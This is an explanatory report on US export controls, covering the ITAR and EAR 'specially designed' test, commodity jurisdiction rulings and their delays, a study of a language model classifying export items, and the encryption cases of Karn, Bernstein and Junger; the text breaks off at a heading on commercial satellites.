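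In August 2026 the State Department made another exception to its rules, for civil aircraft with equipment that detects incoming missiles and uses infrared countermeasures against them. Some airlines use this equipment on dangerous routes, and governments install it on aircraft that carry heads of state. Under the old rules, the modified aircraft was a defense article, even after the equipment was removed. Repairing its brakes for a foreign owner was a defense service, although the brakes on their own fell under the EAR.

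The new rule, effective October 12, 2026, moves the aircraft to the EAR if it is manned, began as a certified civil model and has no other feature that would put it on the munitions list. The equipment stays on the list because the department regards it as "military technology, regardless of its use by civilian entities". An American mechanic no longer needs State's approval to repair the brakes, but still needs it to service the missile-warning system or the wiring installed for that system. If the equipment originally left the United States under a State license, the aircraft can fly between foreign countries without a new authorization for each trip.

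Boeing's executives had argued that nobody would buy an airliner to extract a sensor. For the missile-defense equipment, the department allowed the exception only if the equipment has anti-tamper protection that deters, delays and detects attempts to get at its critical components and software.

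## The "specially designed" test, step by step

Until 2013, the munitions list controlled many parts through catch-all paragraphs rather than by name. The paragraph for military aircraft covered all parts and components "specifically designed or modified" for the listed aircraft, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Definition* (2012), a proposed rule. That paragraph exempted tires, some propellers and parts that were standard on civil aircraft, but not trivial parts. A bolt cut to an unusual length for a fighter could therefore count as a defense article.

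The Commerce list used a similar phrase, "specially designed", which the EAR defined only for missile technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) published the final definition, it reported that companies had filled the gap in different ways. Some applied the missile definition to all their products. Others took a State Department ruling on one item and extended it across whole product lines, and many treated a part as specially designed if they had reshaped it even slightly for a controlled product. A federal appeals court had defined the phrase in *United States v. Lachman* (2004), but exporters had to read the opinion to find the definition. Some commenters argued that the phrase had a natural, easily understood meaning, but the bureau replied that the companies' practices proved otherwise.

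The new definition was part of Export Control Reform, the Obama administration's overhaul of the two lists. Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted a system that dispensed with the easy 95 percent of cases so officials could concentrate on the rest, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2013). The State Department rewrote its list to name the parts that mattered, and Commerce took over many of the others in its 600 series. Much of the catch-all language remained in use but moved to Commerce, so both departments needed "specially designed" to have a fixed meaning.

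BIS wanted exporters, prosecutors and juries to be able to apply the definition without trying to "divine the intentions of the original designer", so its first draft, in July 2011, avoided relying openly on design intent. Commenters found that this made a part's first use decisive. If a company designed a valve for general use and the first buyer put it in a tank, the valve could become specially designed for tanks. BIS brought some design intent back in its June 2012 draft, and the two departments kept it in the final definitions, which took effect on October 15, 2013.

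### When the test applies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014) explain that exporters apply the definition only where a list entry uses the words "specially designed". If an entry names a part without those words, the entry controls that part even if the developer always meant to sell it to civilian customers too.

When the State Department rewrote the aircraft category in 2013, it kept a catch-all only for parts specially designed for certain American aircraft with stealth features, including the B-2, F-22 and F-35. Parts specially designed for other military aircraft moved to Commerce entry 9A610.x, unless the munitions list named them.

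A company may have to run the test three times, once each for the munitions list, the 600 series and the rest of the Commerce list. A part that is not specially designed under State's version may still be specially designed under Commerce's, and BIS says this happens in many cases.

### What paragraph (a) catches

State's version of the test is section 120.41 of the ITAR (eCFR, *Specially designed*). Officials call its structure "catch and release" because paragraph (a) is deliberately broad and paragraph (b) then excludes much of what (a) covers.

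Paragraph (a)(1) covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for meeting or surpassing the performance, characteristics or functions described in the entry. Development means every stage before serial production, including design research, prototypes and pilot production. The regulation's example is an underwater vehicle for swimmers designed to dock with a submarine.

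The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Specially Designed" Decision Tool* explains "peculiarly responsible" with an entry for equipment that sets off explosives electrically. The entry covers a transmitter with a longer range than a garage-door opener, coding that prevents interference and signals specific to blasting caps. The opener itself falls outside the entry, even though someone could use its coded signal to trigger a bomb, because its range is short and its coding is simpler than such equipment usually requires. An item must have gained the relevant properties during development, so being usable for the controlled function is not enough.

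Paragraph (a)(2) is much wider. It covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with a defense article", and does not mention development. The 2012 draft covered parts and components only if they were necessary for the larger product to function as designed. Commenters asked whether airbags or anti-lock brakes modified for a military vehicle were necessary in that sense, and the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the condition. It also declined to use "peculiarly responsible" as the only standard for parts, partly because an unsophisticated part may be essential to repairing a sophisticated weapon.

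The State Department acknowledged that paragraph (a)(2) would capture more than it intended to control. It relied on paragraph (b) to correct this.

### What paragraph (b) releases

An item needs to meet only one of the five releases:

| Release | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prior ruling, (b)(1) | A commodity jurisdiction determination has placed the item under the EAR |
| Simple hardware, (b)(2) | The item is a fastener, washer, spacer, insulator, grommet, bushing, spring, wire or solder, "regardless of form or fit" |
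| Production, (b)(3) | The item has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as one used in or with a product that is or was in production and that the munitions list does not enumerate |
| Shared development, (b)(4) | The developer knew that the item would be for use with both enumerated defense articles and products off the munitions list |
| General purpose, (b)(5) | The developer did not know of any particular product, or type of product, that the item was for |

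"Enumerated" means that an entry describes the product itself, rather than sweeping it in through a catch-all.

The hardware release covers the fighter's bolt. An exporter can go straight to paragraph (b) and stop after confirming that the bolt is a fastener, regardless of its length or the aircraft it is used in. The list of hardware is short, however, so a trivial bracket needs a different release. A commenter asked the State Department to add small assemblies and components of common types, but the department refused because people could then interpret the same facts in different ways.

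The production release covers parts that have come into wider commercial use, even if a company originally designed them for the military. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a company designed a radiator in the 1980s for large military transport vehicles. The radiator later became cheaper, and a manufacturer used it in a fire truck that entered production in 2010. The radiator was then no longer specially designed, and nobody had to find the original drawings or compare civilian sales with military ones. Under State's version, the second product can even be a military vehicle on the Commerce list, as long as the munitions list does not enumerate it.

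An item is "equivalent" here only if a company has changed its form solely to make it fit. BIS considered a more flexible exception for insignificant changes but rejected it because a minor change in one product may be important in another.

The general-purpose release suits parts such as electronic components sold from a catalog for use in all kinds of equipment. The regulation's example of a particular product is the F/A-18 fighter, and its example of a type is aircraft. BIS's guidance is not entirely consistent about parts with several known uses. In its 2013 rule, BIS wrote that a developer who knows a part is for an aircraft cannot use this release. Yet in its FAQs, BIS answers "yes" when a company asks whether it can use the release for a component developed for machine tools, medical equipment and aircraft. Such a company may be safer relying on the shared-development release, if it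 has the records to support it.

### The test as a formula

The whole test fits on one line:

S = (C₁ ∨ C₂) ∧ ¬(P ∧ (R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ R₃ ∨ R₄ ∨ R₅))

The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". S is true if the item is specially designed. P is true if the item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or software. C₁ is true if the item has properties peculiarly responsible for a controlled function. C₂ is true if P is true and the item is for use in or with a defense article. R₁ to R₅ are the releases, in the order of the table.

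The formula includes P because paragraph (b) applies only to items for which P is true. For a complete aircraft or vehicle, P and C₂ are both false, so the formula reduces to S = C₁. A complete vehicle that has the controlled properties as a result of development is therefore specially designed, even if its maker planned a civilian version from the start. The maker of a component could use the same plan as grounds for release under paragraph (b).

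The list of five includes software, whether or not it is a finished product. A complete program can therefore be specially designed merely because it is for use with a defense article. Its developer can still use any release except the one for hardware.

### Documents and "knowledge"

The shared-development and general-purpose releases depend on what the developer intended. Under a note in the regulation, documents "contemporaneous with" the part's development must, taken together, establish that the release applies. The note's examples are concept design information, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts. Without such documents, the exporter cannot use either release, even if its account of the part's origins is true.

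A sworn statement from the chief engineer ten years later would not be enough by itself. Records from the development period can be enough even if the company obtains them later, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets the company reconsider these releases when it does. A commenter proposed adding military specifications to the examples, but BIS declined because such specifications are only one factor and generally do not determine jurisdiction.

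The departments' drafts referred to the developer's "reasonable expectation" of how customers would use the part, but the final versions refer to the developer's "knowledge", which BIS considered more objective. Under the eCFR text, a developer has knowledge if it knows that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if it is aware of a high probability of either. Officials can infer this awareness if the developer consciously disregards facts it knows or deliberately avoids learning others.

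A developer's knowledge of how its product will be used helps it qualify for the shared-development release but can disqualify it from the general-purpose release. For shared development, the company has to show that it knew of both uses, and a vague hope of civilian sales is not enough. For general purpose, it has to show that it had no particular product or type of product in mind. If a company suspects that its new seal will go into a missile and deliberately avoids asking the customer, officials can treat it as having known, and it then loses the general-purpose release.

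### How Commerce's version differs

The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the EAR definition as essentially the same as State's, but several of the differences affect results.

- *Prior rulings.* A company can also get a release through a BIS classification, if Commerce, State and Defense all agree that the part does not warrant control as specially designed.
- *Production.* The product already in production must be in EAR99 or on the Commerce list only for anti-terrorism reasons, which is a light level of control. A part shared with a military truck in the 600 series could meet State's version of this release but not Commerce's.
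- *Exclusions from control.* Some Commerce entries use "specially designed" to say what they do not cover, as with certain semi-finished materials for sporting goods such as golf clubs. There the exporter applies only paragraph (a). Otherwise, a release would bring the golf club material back under control.

Commerce also has a sixth release, (b)(6), for items that a company developed either exclusively for EAR99 products or for both EAR99 products and products controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons. The company needs documents from the development period, as it does for the other two releases based on purpose.

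The ITAR has no sixth release, which leaves a small gap. Suppose a company designs a valve only for a civilian drilling rig, the rig never reaches production, and the company sells the valve for use in a listed missile. Read literally, State's shared-development release does not apply, because the company did not develop the valve with a defense article in mind. Nor does the general-purpose release, because the valve was designed for a particular product, or the production release, because the rig was never produced. The company would need either a ruling from the State Department or a different civilian product that is in production and uses an equivalent valve.

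### Two worked examples

The following two cases are hypothetical but based on a fuel pump and an actuator from BIS's own explanations. In both, the part is for the F-35, so the 2013 catch-all for stealth aircraft applies. Both cases assume that no other entry on the munitions list names the part.

A company makes a fuel pump for a civil aircraft that is already in production. It then develops a version for the F-35, with a different housing to fit the available space and stronger materials so it can pump at higher pressure.

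1. The pump is a component for use in a defense article, so paragraph (a)(2) catches it.
2. There is no prior ruling, and a pump is not on the list of simple hardware.
3. The new housing would be acceptable under the production release, because the company changed it solely for fit. The higher pressure is a change in performance, so the release fails.
4. The contract and design papers for the new version mention only the F-35. They defeat the shared-development release, and because they name a particular aircraft, they defeat the general-purpose release too.

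The F-35 pump is specially designed because of its pressure, so the ITAR governs it. If the company had changed only the housing, it could have used the production release without showing a development record.

Another company designs an actuator, a device that moves a mechanical part, to open the landing-gear doors on both the F-35 and a new airliner that is still in development.

1. Paragraph (a)(2) catches the actuator for the same reason as the pump.
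2. There is again no prior ruling, and the actuator is not simple hardware.
3. The production release fails for now, since the airliner is not in production and no other product uses an equivalent actuator.
4. The company has a concept design with mountings for both aircraft and a supply contract with the airliner's manufacturer, both dated before serial production of the actuator began. Together they show that it knew of both uses, so the shared-development release applies.

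The F-35 catch-all does not cover the actuator, but it would have if the company had lost the two documents it used as evidence. The company still has to classify the actuator under the Commerce list, where it may have to run the test again.

### Weak points and the regulators' answers

Suppose a third company makes an actuator physically identical to the first company's, but under a contract that mentions only the F-35. Its actuator is specially designed. Once the airliner enters production with the first company's actuator, the third company can use the production release, and the two actuators are treated the same. If the manufacturer cancels the airliner, the difference in treatment could be permanent. The first company would keep its release, because the State Department agreed that exporters need not revisit a shared-development decision after an item reaches the market.

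One commenter urged the department to drop design intent and look at the characteristics that give an item its military function. The department replied that it still used design intent but had tried to keep it "to a minimum". The Bureau of Industry and Security defended design intent more fully, building on the rule that a later buyer's use does not change an item's status. It argued that if an item is so significant that its designer's intentions should not matter, the government has an obligation to name it on one of the lists.

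This division of labor is reasonable as long as officials can recognize the significant items and describe them in time. The catch-all then covers only parts that matter mainly because of what they belong to, and for those parts evidence of the developer's purpose is at least relevant. An item with a dangerous capability that nobody intended is harder to handle this way because it needs its own entry.

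The dependence on old records creates a second problem. A reseller or laboratory may not know what the developer intended, and the developer's files may be decades old or gone. BIS expects such exporters to obtain documents from the developer or use another release. It argued that if a company really developed an old part for lightly controlled products or for no particular purpose, "the chances are good" that someone has since used it in such a product. That is fair for a commercially successful part, but it does not help with a part meant for both markets that only the military ever bought.

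Companies can also write their records with the test in mind. BIS said in its 2012 proposal that the rule would give companies an incentive to keep development documents for the life of the product. But the rule also rewards a company for naming a civilian product in an early marketing plan, which is easy to do. The regulation offers some protection, since officials look at the documents as a whole and the developer must have known of the civilian use. A supply contract with an outside customer is also much better evidence than a company's own forecast. Still, the company writes most of these documents itself, and officials may not read them for years.

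A commenter pointed out a related loophole. Because the definition of development covers only the stages before serial production, a manufacturer could design a weaker product, start production and then upgrade it. The State Department accepted the point in part and revised a note on products that return to development. In its companion rule, BIS distinguished improvements in reliability or maintainability, which leave a product "in production", from changes to its basic performance or capability.

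The definition was also stricter than many exporters expected. ION, which supplies equipment for seismic surveys, complained that the 2012 draft would tighten controls on items already on the Commerce list. BIS conceded that the number of specially designed items might grow, and that the document rule was "a more aggressive control stance" than many people thought they were living under. It considered this better for national security and said the rules would be more predictable and easier to follow. It wanted a test that ten people, given the same facts, would answer the same way.

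The formula comes fairly close to that aim once the facts are settled, as the pump and the actuator show. But two exporters with different records can still classify the same part differently. One commenter predicted this, along with a surge in requests for official rulings. The State Department acknowledged the concern but judged that the long-term benefits would outweigh the short-term burdens. If a part meets none of the other releases, a commodity jurisdiction ruling that places it under the EAR also releases it, and the company does not need development records to rely on that ruling.

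## How a commodity jurisdiction request is decided

Most exporters classify their products themselves and never ask the government for a ruling. The Directorate of Defense Trade Controls' *Commodity Jurisdiction (CJ) FAQs*, from about 2007, stated that most manufacturers are able to do this. Exporters have to read the lists in a set order, because a product can fit more than one entry.

### The order of review

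An exporter starts with the munitions list. Under the eCFR's *General Policies and Processes*, the exporter uses the item's general characteristics to find the right category, then looks there for an entry that matches the item's particular characteristics and functions. An entry that names the item takes precedence over a "specially designed" catch-all that also covers it.

If no entry on the munitions list describes the item, the exporter moves to the Commerce list and begins with the 600 series. These entries cover less sensitive military items and have a 6 as their third character, as in 9A610. The State Department and BIS began filling the series in 2013 with aircraft, gas turbine engines and related items that the President had determined no longer warranted control on the munitions list. The exporter then checks the other Commerce entries. An item that none of them describes is classified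 as EAR99.

Suppose a company makes a bracket for an unarmed army truck. No munitions entry names the bracket, but 0A606, the 600-series entry for military vehicles, has a catch-all for specially designed parts, so the company applies Commerce's version of the "specially designed" test. If an EAR99 delivery van already in production uses an equivalent bracket, the production release takes the part out of the 600 series. The company then checks the remaining entries, finds none that covers the bracket and classifies it as EAR99. A company that skipped the 600 series would also choose EAR99, but it would be wrong if no such van existed.

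Moving an item to the 600 series loosens the controls on it but does not remove them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*, exporters made 181,114 shipments of 600-series items that year, worth more than $8 billion. A BIS license was the most common authorization, at 45.6%, while 12.3% needed no license. BIS processed 12,328 license applications for the series and denied 42.

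### Filing a request

Filing a commodity jurisdiction request is voluntary. Under the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*, an exporter can file one if it doubts whether the munitions list covers its item, or if it accepts that the list does and wants the government to consider removing the item.

Revisions to the list tend to create new doubts about which agency regulates an item. Export Compliance Daily's *DDTC to Finalize USML Changes, Create Underwater Drone License Exemption* (2025) reported that when the State Department announced changes in August 2025, it urged exporters to work out which agency now regulated their items and to consider a commodity jurisdiction request if unsure. The department has since proposed another revision of the list and related definitions, with comments due by November 30, 2026, according to *State Dept. Asks Feedback on Export Product Reviews* (2026), from the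 federal rule tracker PRIA.

The applicant files Form DS-4076 online and does not have to register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) first. Each request covers one item. DDTC's older *CJ Guidelines* told companies not to submit a whole product catalog.

The State Department estimated in January 2026 that it would receive about 300 requests a year, each taking four hours to prepare. Its *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026) gave the same figures in March. The department's earlier *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2022) had estimated 400 requests. Four hours seems low for a company that has to reconstruct the history of an old part.

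The department generally accepts requests only from the original manufacturer or someone it has authorized, because the manufacturer usually knows the most about how the item was developed and who has bought it. If the manufacturer has closed or does not respond, another company can file with a letter explaining why it has no authorization. The department then decides whether it can process the request.

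A favorable ruling does not by itself permit an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* explains that a determination only identifies the licensing authority. *New DDTC AES Data Element and Response Message*, a notice to exporters about electronic filing, says that a company that cannot wait for the ruling may apply for a State Department license before it arrives.

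### What the agencies weigh

DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce departments on each request, and other agencies and industry where appropriate. The other departments make recommendations and State decides. The factors, listed in the eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, depend on the question:

| Question | Factors |
|---|---|
| Does the item meet the criteria for a defense article, or match the performance of one on the list? | Form and fit; function and performance capability; the history of its design, development and use, with specifications, brochures and similar documents |
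| Does the item give a critical military or intelligence advantage that warrants control under Category XXI? | Function and performance capability; the controls other countries impose, including through the Wassenaar Arrangement |

Form is an item's shape, size and weight, and fit is how it connects to other things. Function is what the item does, and performance capability is how well it does that. An applicant whose item looks like a listed part can therefore point to the item's weaker performance, or to records showing that the applicant designed it for another purpose.

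The Category XXI factors omit form, fit and design history, so an applicant facing control under that category gains little by showing that it built the product for civilian customers. It would do better to argue that the advantage is not critical or that other countries do not control the product. Foreign controls matter because a buyer refused by an American company may buy the same thing elsewhere.

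The regulation leaves disagreements among the three departments to "established procedures". The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, issued guidance on this in 1996, after disputes between State and Commerce. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes the timetable, which gave Commerce and Defense up to 45 days to make recommendations. State was to send them an initial determination by day 55, with or without their advice, and it became final unless one of them objected within five days. A department that objected could take the case to higher levels of the State Department and ultimately to the President, but the whole process was supposed to take no more than 95 days.

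### Deadlines, appeals and Congress

The current regulation gives applicants weaker assurances about timing and sets no deadline for DDTC's ruling. DDTC must send a preliminary response within 10 working days of receiving a complete request. If it has not ruled after 45 days, the applicant may write to the director of the Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy and ask for expedited processing.

An applicant can appeal to the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls, who must answer in writing within 30 days. The applicant can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs, for whom the regulation sets no deadline. Both officials work for the State Department, which made the original decision.

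The courts offer little help after that, because section 38(h) of the Arms Export Control Act bars judicial review of the government's designation of items as defense articles. That provision does not mention constitutional claims, which is partly why people who wanted to publish encryption code argued their cases under the First Amendment.

The State Department must also notify Congress at least 30 days before it removes any item from the munitions list. On a plain reading, a ruling that the list never covered an item needs no notice, since it removes nothing. Removal can take much longer than 30 days. The executive branch started the notice period for transferring control of many firearms to Commerce on February 4, 2019, according to FreightWaves' *GAO*, but GAO later noted that the transfer did not happen until March 2020.

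### How long rulings take and how they come out

The most detailed audit of the procedure is now old. GAO examined all 802 determinations that the State Department made between October 1997 and May 2001, or about 220 a year. Of these, 62% took longer than the 95-day maximum, and a quarter took twice as long as it allowed. Processing times later fell:

| Period | Time to a ruling | Target |
|---|---|---|
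| October 1997 to May 2001 | Median of 118 days | 95 days at most |
| First half of 2007 | Median of 106 days | 60 days |
| Late 2013 | About 60 days | 60 days |

DDTC published the 2007 median in its FAQs, and the 2013 figure comes from a notice reproduced in Visual Compliance's *Directorate of Defense Trade Controls Review of Newly Submitted Commodity Jurisdiction Requests*. DDTC's later *FAQ CJ* attributed part of the improvement to electronic filing, which became mandatory in September 2010.

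GAO traced much of the earlier delay to the departments that State consults. Commerce took a median of 81 days to give its recommendation and Defense took 69, although each was allowed 45. Officials at both said that jurisdiction requests were a low priority compared with license applications, and Defense had only one official administering them. State was reluctant to rule without their advice, so it rarely used its power to force a decision by making an initial determination. Defense later assigned a second person, and GAO closed its related recommendation as implemented.

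Commerce and Defense also conflicted in 35% of the cases where both made recommendations, which added a median of 51 days. These were difficult cases, since companies had already classified the easy ones themselves, but the rate is still high for specialists reading the same regulations. At the time, the departments had to judge whether an item had predominant civil applications, the condition that State dropped in 2013. GAO found several files in which Commerce had not fully addressed that condition.

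State assigned 36% of the items to Commerce. That share may be quite different today, because the 2013 reforms changed both the standard and the lists. In fiscal year 2023, BIS gave State recommendations on 191 requests.

Delays can cost applicants business. While a request was pending, the item generally stayed under State's controls, and American law barred most exports of munitions to China. One company told GAO that it could not compete for a significant Chinese contract while it waited more than a year for a decision. State eventually ruled that the item belonged under Commerce's controls, so the restriction that had kept the company from competing did not apply.

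A policy dispute can stop the procedure. After a change in the law moved commercial satellites and "related items" to State in 1999, State and Commerce disagreed about which items were related. At the National Security Council's direction, State put 33 requests for space items on hold, although the departments had the experts and product files needed to decide them. When GAO reported in 2002, most of the requests had been open since 1999. In the meantime, four of the companies exported their items through State, while a fifth, on Commerce's advice, exported through Commerce.

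### Classification requests at Commerce

An exporter that is confident the EAR covers its item but unsure which entry applies can ask BIS for a classification instead. This channel is much busier. In fiscal year 2023, BIS closed 3,700 classification requests, including 1,100 for encryption, and took an average of 201 days, compared with 38 days for a license application. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average license time of 62 days for 2025 but no comparable figure for classifications.

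A BIS classification does not determine which department has jurisdiction over an item, and GAO examined what happened when BIS issued classifications without consulting State and Defense. In fiscal years 1998 through 2001, BIS completed 12,457 classification requests and referred 40 to the two departments. The departments agreed that 12 of the 40 items fell under State's jurisdiction and 9 under Commerce's. Another 18 needed a full jurisdiction review, and one company withdrew its request.

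GAO identified 253 more requests that appeared to meet Commerce's criteria for referral. In 212 of them, BIS had told the company that its item was under State's control or needed a jurisdiction ruling, but had not told State. Several of the companies then failed to register with State, although the law requires it.

Commerce rejected these findings and denied that it had misclassified any State-controlled items. Its officials argued that their reviewers had enough experience to recognize military items and that more referrals would slow the process down. GAO stood by its conclusions and had specific cases to support them. One company had obtained a BIS classification that let it export explosive detection devices to most countries without a license. A competitor selling the same devices under State licenses complained to State, which then ruled that they were defense articles. Until that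 ruling, the first company could deliver faster. *Export Controls*, GAO's April 2008 testimony to Congress, describes another State-controlled item that Commerce had treated as under its own jurisdiction.

Such errors are hard to catch later. About two-thirds of the classifications GAO studied were for items that generally needed no license for most destinations. The classification request could be the only time any official looked at those items.

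### Testing a language model on classification

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in 2026 that BIS use AI to reduce this workload. The institute's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 by asking it for the ECCNs of a few example items. The model's only tool let it look up the Code of Federal Regulations. The researchers described its answers qualitatively and did not calculate an accuracy rate.

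The model searched the EAR, combined a list entry with a definition from another part of the regulations, and converted units correctly. It recognized an Nvidia Vera Rubin accelerator board from a photograph alone, and identified a controlled chipmaking machine from its maker and model name, even though a researcher had mistyped the name. But some questions contained hints. In one answer, the model wrote that the description gave exactly the measurements specified in a particular entry. Real applicants send datasheets and letters full of irrelevant detail, so the institute called for tests with realistic files, unusual items and models from several companies.

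The institute considered no errors acceptable in such a system, and it argued that checking a classification takes as much work as making one, so human review would save no labor. A model would have to be at least as reliable as a licensing officer. The argument about checking is strongest for EAR99, where a reviewer has to confirm that no entry on the list applies. It is weaker when the model cites a particular entry and the item plainly exceeds that entry's threshold. GAO's cases indicate that licensing officers also make mistakes, but the institute did not measure how often. A useful trial would give officers and models the same files and compare their errors.

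Even a good result would apply more to Commerce classifications than to jurisdiction rulings, because the institute's examples depended on specifications and product identity. A jurisdiction request may depend on a developer's old contracts, or on whether a military advantage is critical, and the three departments can read the same file and disagree about that.

### What a ruling settles

Both departments will follow a jurisdiction determination, and a company cannot get such an answer from BIS alone. BIS acknowledges that DDTC has the final say. DDTC also issues advisory opinions on how to interpret the ITAR, but these do not authorize exports or bind the department to grant or deny authorization.

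A determination also carries over into later classifications. If State previously ruled that a part was not subject to the ITAR, and the part was then classified as EAR99 or under an ordinary dual-use entry, it does not become a 600-series item under the newer rules. The exporter skips that series and checks the rest of the Commerce list, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *If I have a past commodity jurisdiction determination*. A company can therefore design a product line around a ruling without worrying that the next reorganization of the lists will undo it, though State could still add the item to the munitions list by name.

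Other companies may learn little from the ruling, because the regulation does not require the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) to publish or explain its determinations. A company with a similar product may have to file its own request to find out how the department reasons. Some applicants told GAO that they could not even find out the status of their own requests, and in 2013 the monthly processing times that DDTC published did not include jurisdiction requests.

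The procedure also depends on companies to file requests, and they have reasons not to. A manufacturer that has classified its product as EAR99 can sell it almost anywhere, and a request could lead to the product being classified as a defense article. Officials at two companies told GAO that delays had made them reluctant to file again.

When the State Department invited public comments on the form in 2026, several commenters objected that people without the manufacturer's permission could not use a request to alert the government to defense articles leaving the country without authorization. The department replied that the procedure was not meant for this and that they should send a tip by email or phone. It treats tips confidentially and does not tell senders what it did about them, so someone who reports a misclassified product may never learn whether the department agreed.

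## Encryption, satellites and gun files: items that changed lists

A commodity jurisdiction ruling applies the munitions list as it stands. Moving a whole class of products between agencies requires changing the list. President Clinton moved most encryption to the Commerce Department in 1996, Congress moved commercial satellites to the State Department in 1999, and the State Department transferred most ordinary firearms, along with the files for printing them, to Commerce in 2020.

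### Encryption: a book and a disk

In the early 1990s the munitions list covered most software for keeping data secret. The State Department's 1992 regulations placed it in Category XIII, "Auxiliary Military Equipment", and described it as cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality". That description covered commercial email encryption programs as well as military ones. The department exempted specific types of civilian product, including cash machines, pay-television receivers, antivirus programs and tools that only check passwords, but not general encryption of files and messages.

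The government feared that if good encryption spread, foreign intelligence targets would find it easier to hide their communications from the United States.

To test the category, an engineer named Philip Karn asked the State Department in February 1994 whether Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* was a defense article. The book printed the source code, the human-readable form of a program, for a number of encryption algorithms. Within three weeks the department answered that the book was not a defense article. Karn then submitted a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a defense article. He appealed twice, and the U.S. Department of State (1995) issued its final refusal in June, 15 months after he had filed the request for the disk.

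Karn argued that the code was in the public domain, since anyone could buy the book. The government replied that the exclusion for published information applied only to technical data, and that the munitions list covered cryptographic software as an article in its own right. On this view the disk was a product, like a radio, and publishing its contents did not exempt it.

Karn sued, but a federal judge in Washington, Richey (1996), ruled against him in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. Karn argued that the Arms Export Control Act's bar on judicial review applied only to the wording of the list, so a court could still decide whether the list covered his disk. Richey called this reading "strained and unreasonable" and warned that it would let every disappointed applicant sue.

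Karn also argued that the control violated his freedom of speech, and Richey assumed that the First Amendment covered the source code. He then applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a Supreme Court case about burning draft cards. The test allows the government to restrict speech incidentally if it pursues an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed and restricts no more speech than necessary. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the code from the book or the internet. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he declined to examine.

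Richey also found it rational to treat the book and the disk differently, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. The difference was small, since only one person abroad had to type or scan the code and everyone else could copy the file.

### The 1996 transfer and the later loosening

Eight months after that ruling, Clinton (1996), in *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy*, ordered the transfer of encryption to Commerce. He said that encryption was increasingly used to protect privacy outside the military and that the market for it was important to the American economy. Encryption specifically designed or modified for military applications stayed on the munitions list.

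After the transfer, exports of the software to every destination still needed case-by-case review at first, and Clinton denied encryption the usual de minimis exemption for foreign products. Putting encryption software on a website that people abroad could reach counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions to keep them out. Clinton also directed Commerce to treat source code as a product rather than as technology, on the ground that the government controlled it for what it could do, not for any information it conveyed.

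He gave Commerce similar freedom over foreign supply. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13026* (1996), the department could consider comparable foreign products but did not have to grant a license or lift a control because of them. Commerce's interim rule, published in the Federal Register (1996) on December 30, also carried out a plan for worldwide key management. Companies could export somewhat stronger products, with 56-bit keys, if they committed to adding a way for the authorities to recover the keys.

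Karn's disk shows how little changed at first. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the lower court because Commerce had taken over the licensing. Commerce then classified the disk and kept it under export control. Lewis, the official responsible, cited Richey's ruling in the department's letter to Karn as support for the new regulations.

The larger change came in January 2000, when the government let companies sell retail encryption of any key length to most private customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could also publish encryption source code online after sending the government the web address. Since 2021, that notice has been required only for code that uses non-standard cryptography. Encryption remains on the Commerce list, but ordinary products can now be exported with little delay.

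### Bernstein and Junger

In 1992, Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish an encryption method he called Snuffle. The regulations controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a fixed-length output that is impractical to reverse, and Snuffle could turn almost any such function into an encryption system. Bernstein's code, less than four printed pages, left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one.

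The State Department told him he needed a license for the code, instructions in English and his academic paper. It dropped the claim about the paper in June 1995, after he sued. A district judge ruled in his favor against the State Department's regulations in 1996 and against the Commerce Department's in 1997.

A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in May 1999. Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a license before publication was therefore a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts tolerate least. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they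 referred the case to the President, and the regulations barred applicants from going to court.

The holding was narrow. Fletcher wrote that much software is surely not expressive and gave no opinion on compiled object code. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, considered source code a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people who obtain it want to keep messages secret and have no interest in any idea it expresses. He was probably right about most users, but Bernstein had filed extensive evidence of how cryptographers communicate, and the government had offered nothing to rebut it.

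The ruling stood for less than five months. In September 1999 the court's chief judge withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999). The January 2000 rule came out before the panel could do so, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. In July 1997 Commerce decided that its controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. It kept State's distinction between books and disks, letting him export the first chapter of his textbook in print but saying he would need a license for an electronic copy if it contained controlled code.

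In *Junger v. Daley*, decided in April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects computer source code (Martin, 2000). Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. How far the government may regulate code still depends partly on what the code can do. Martin wrote that national security could outweigh the speech interest, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back for review under the new regulations without deciding whether they were valid.

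### Commercial satellites

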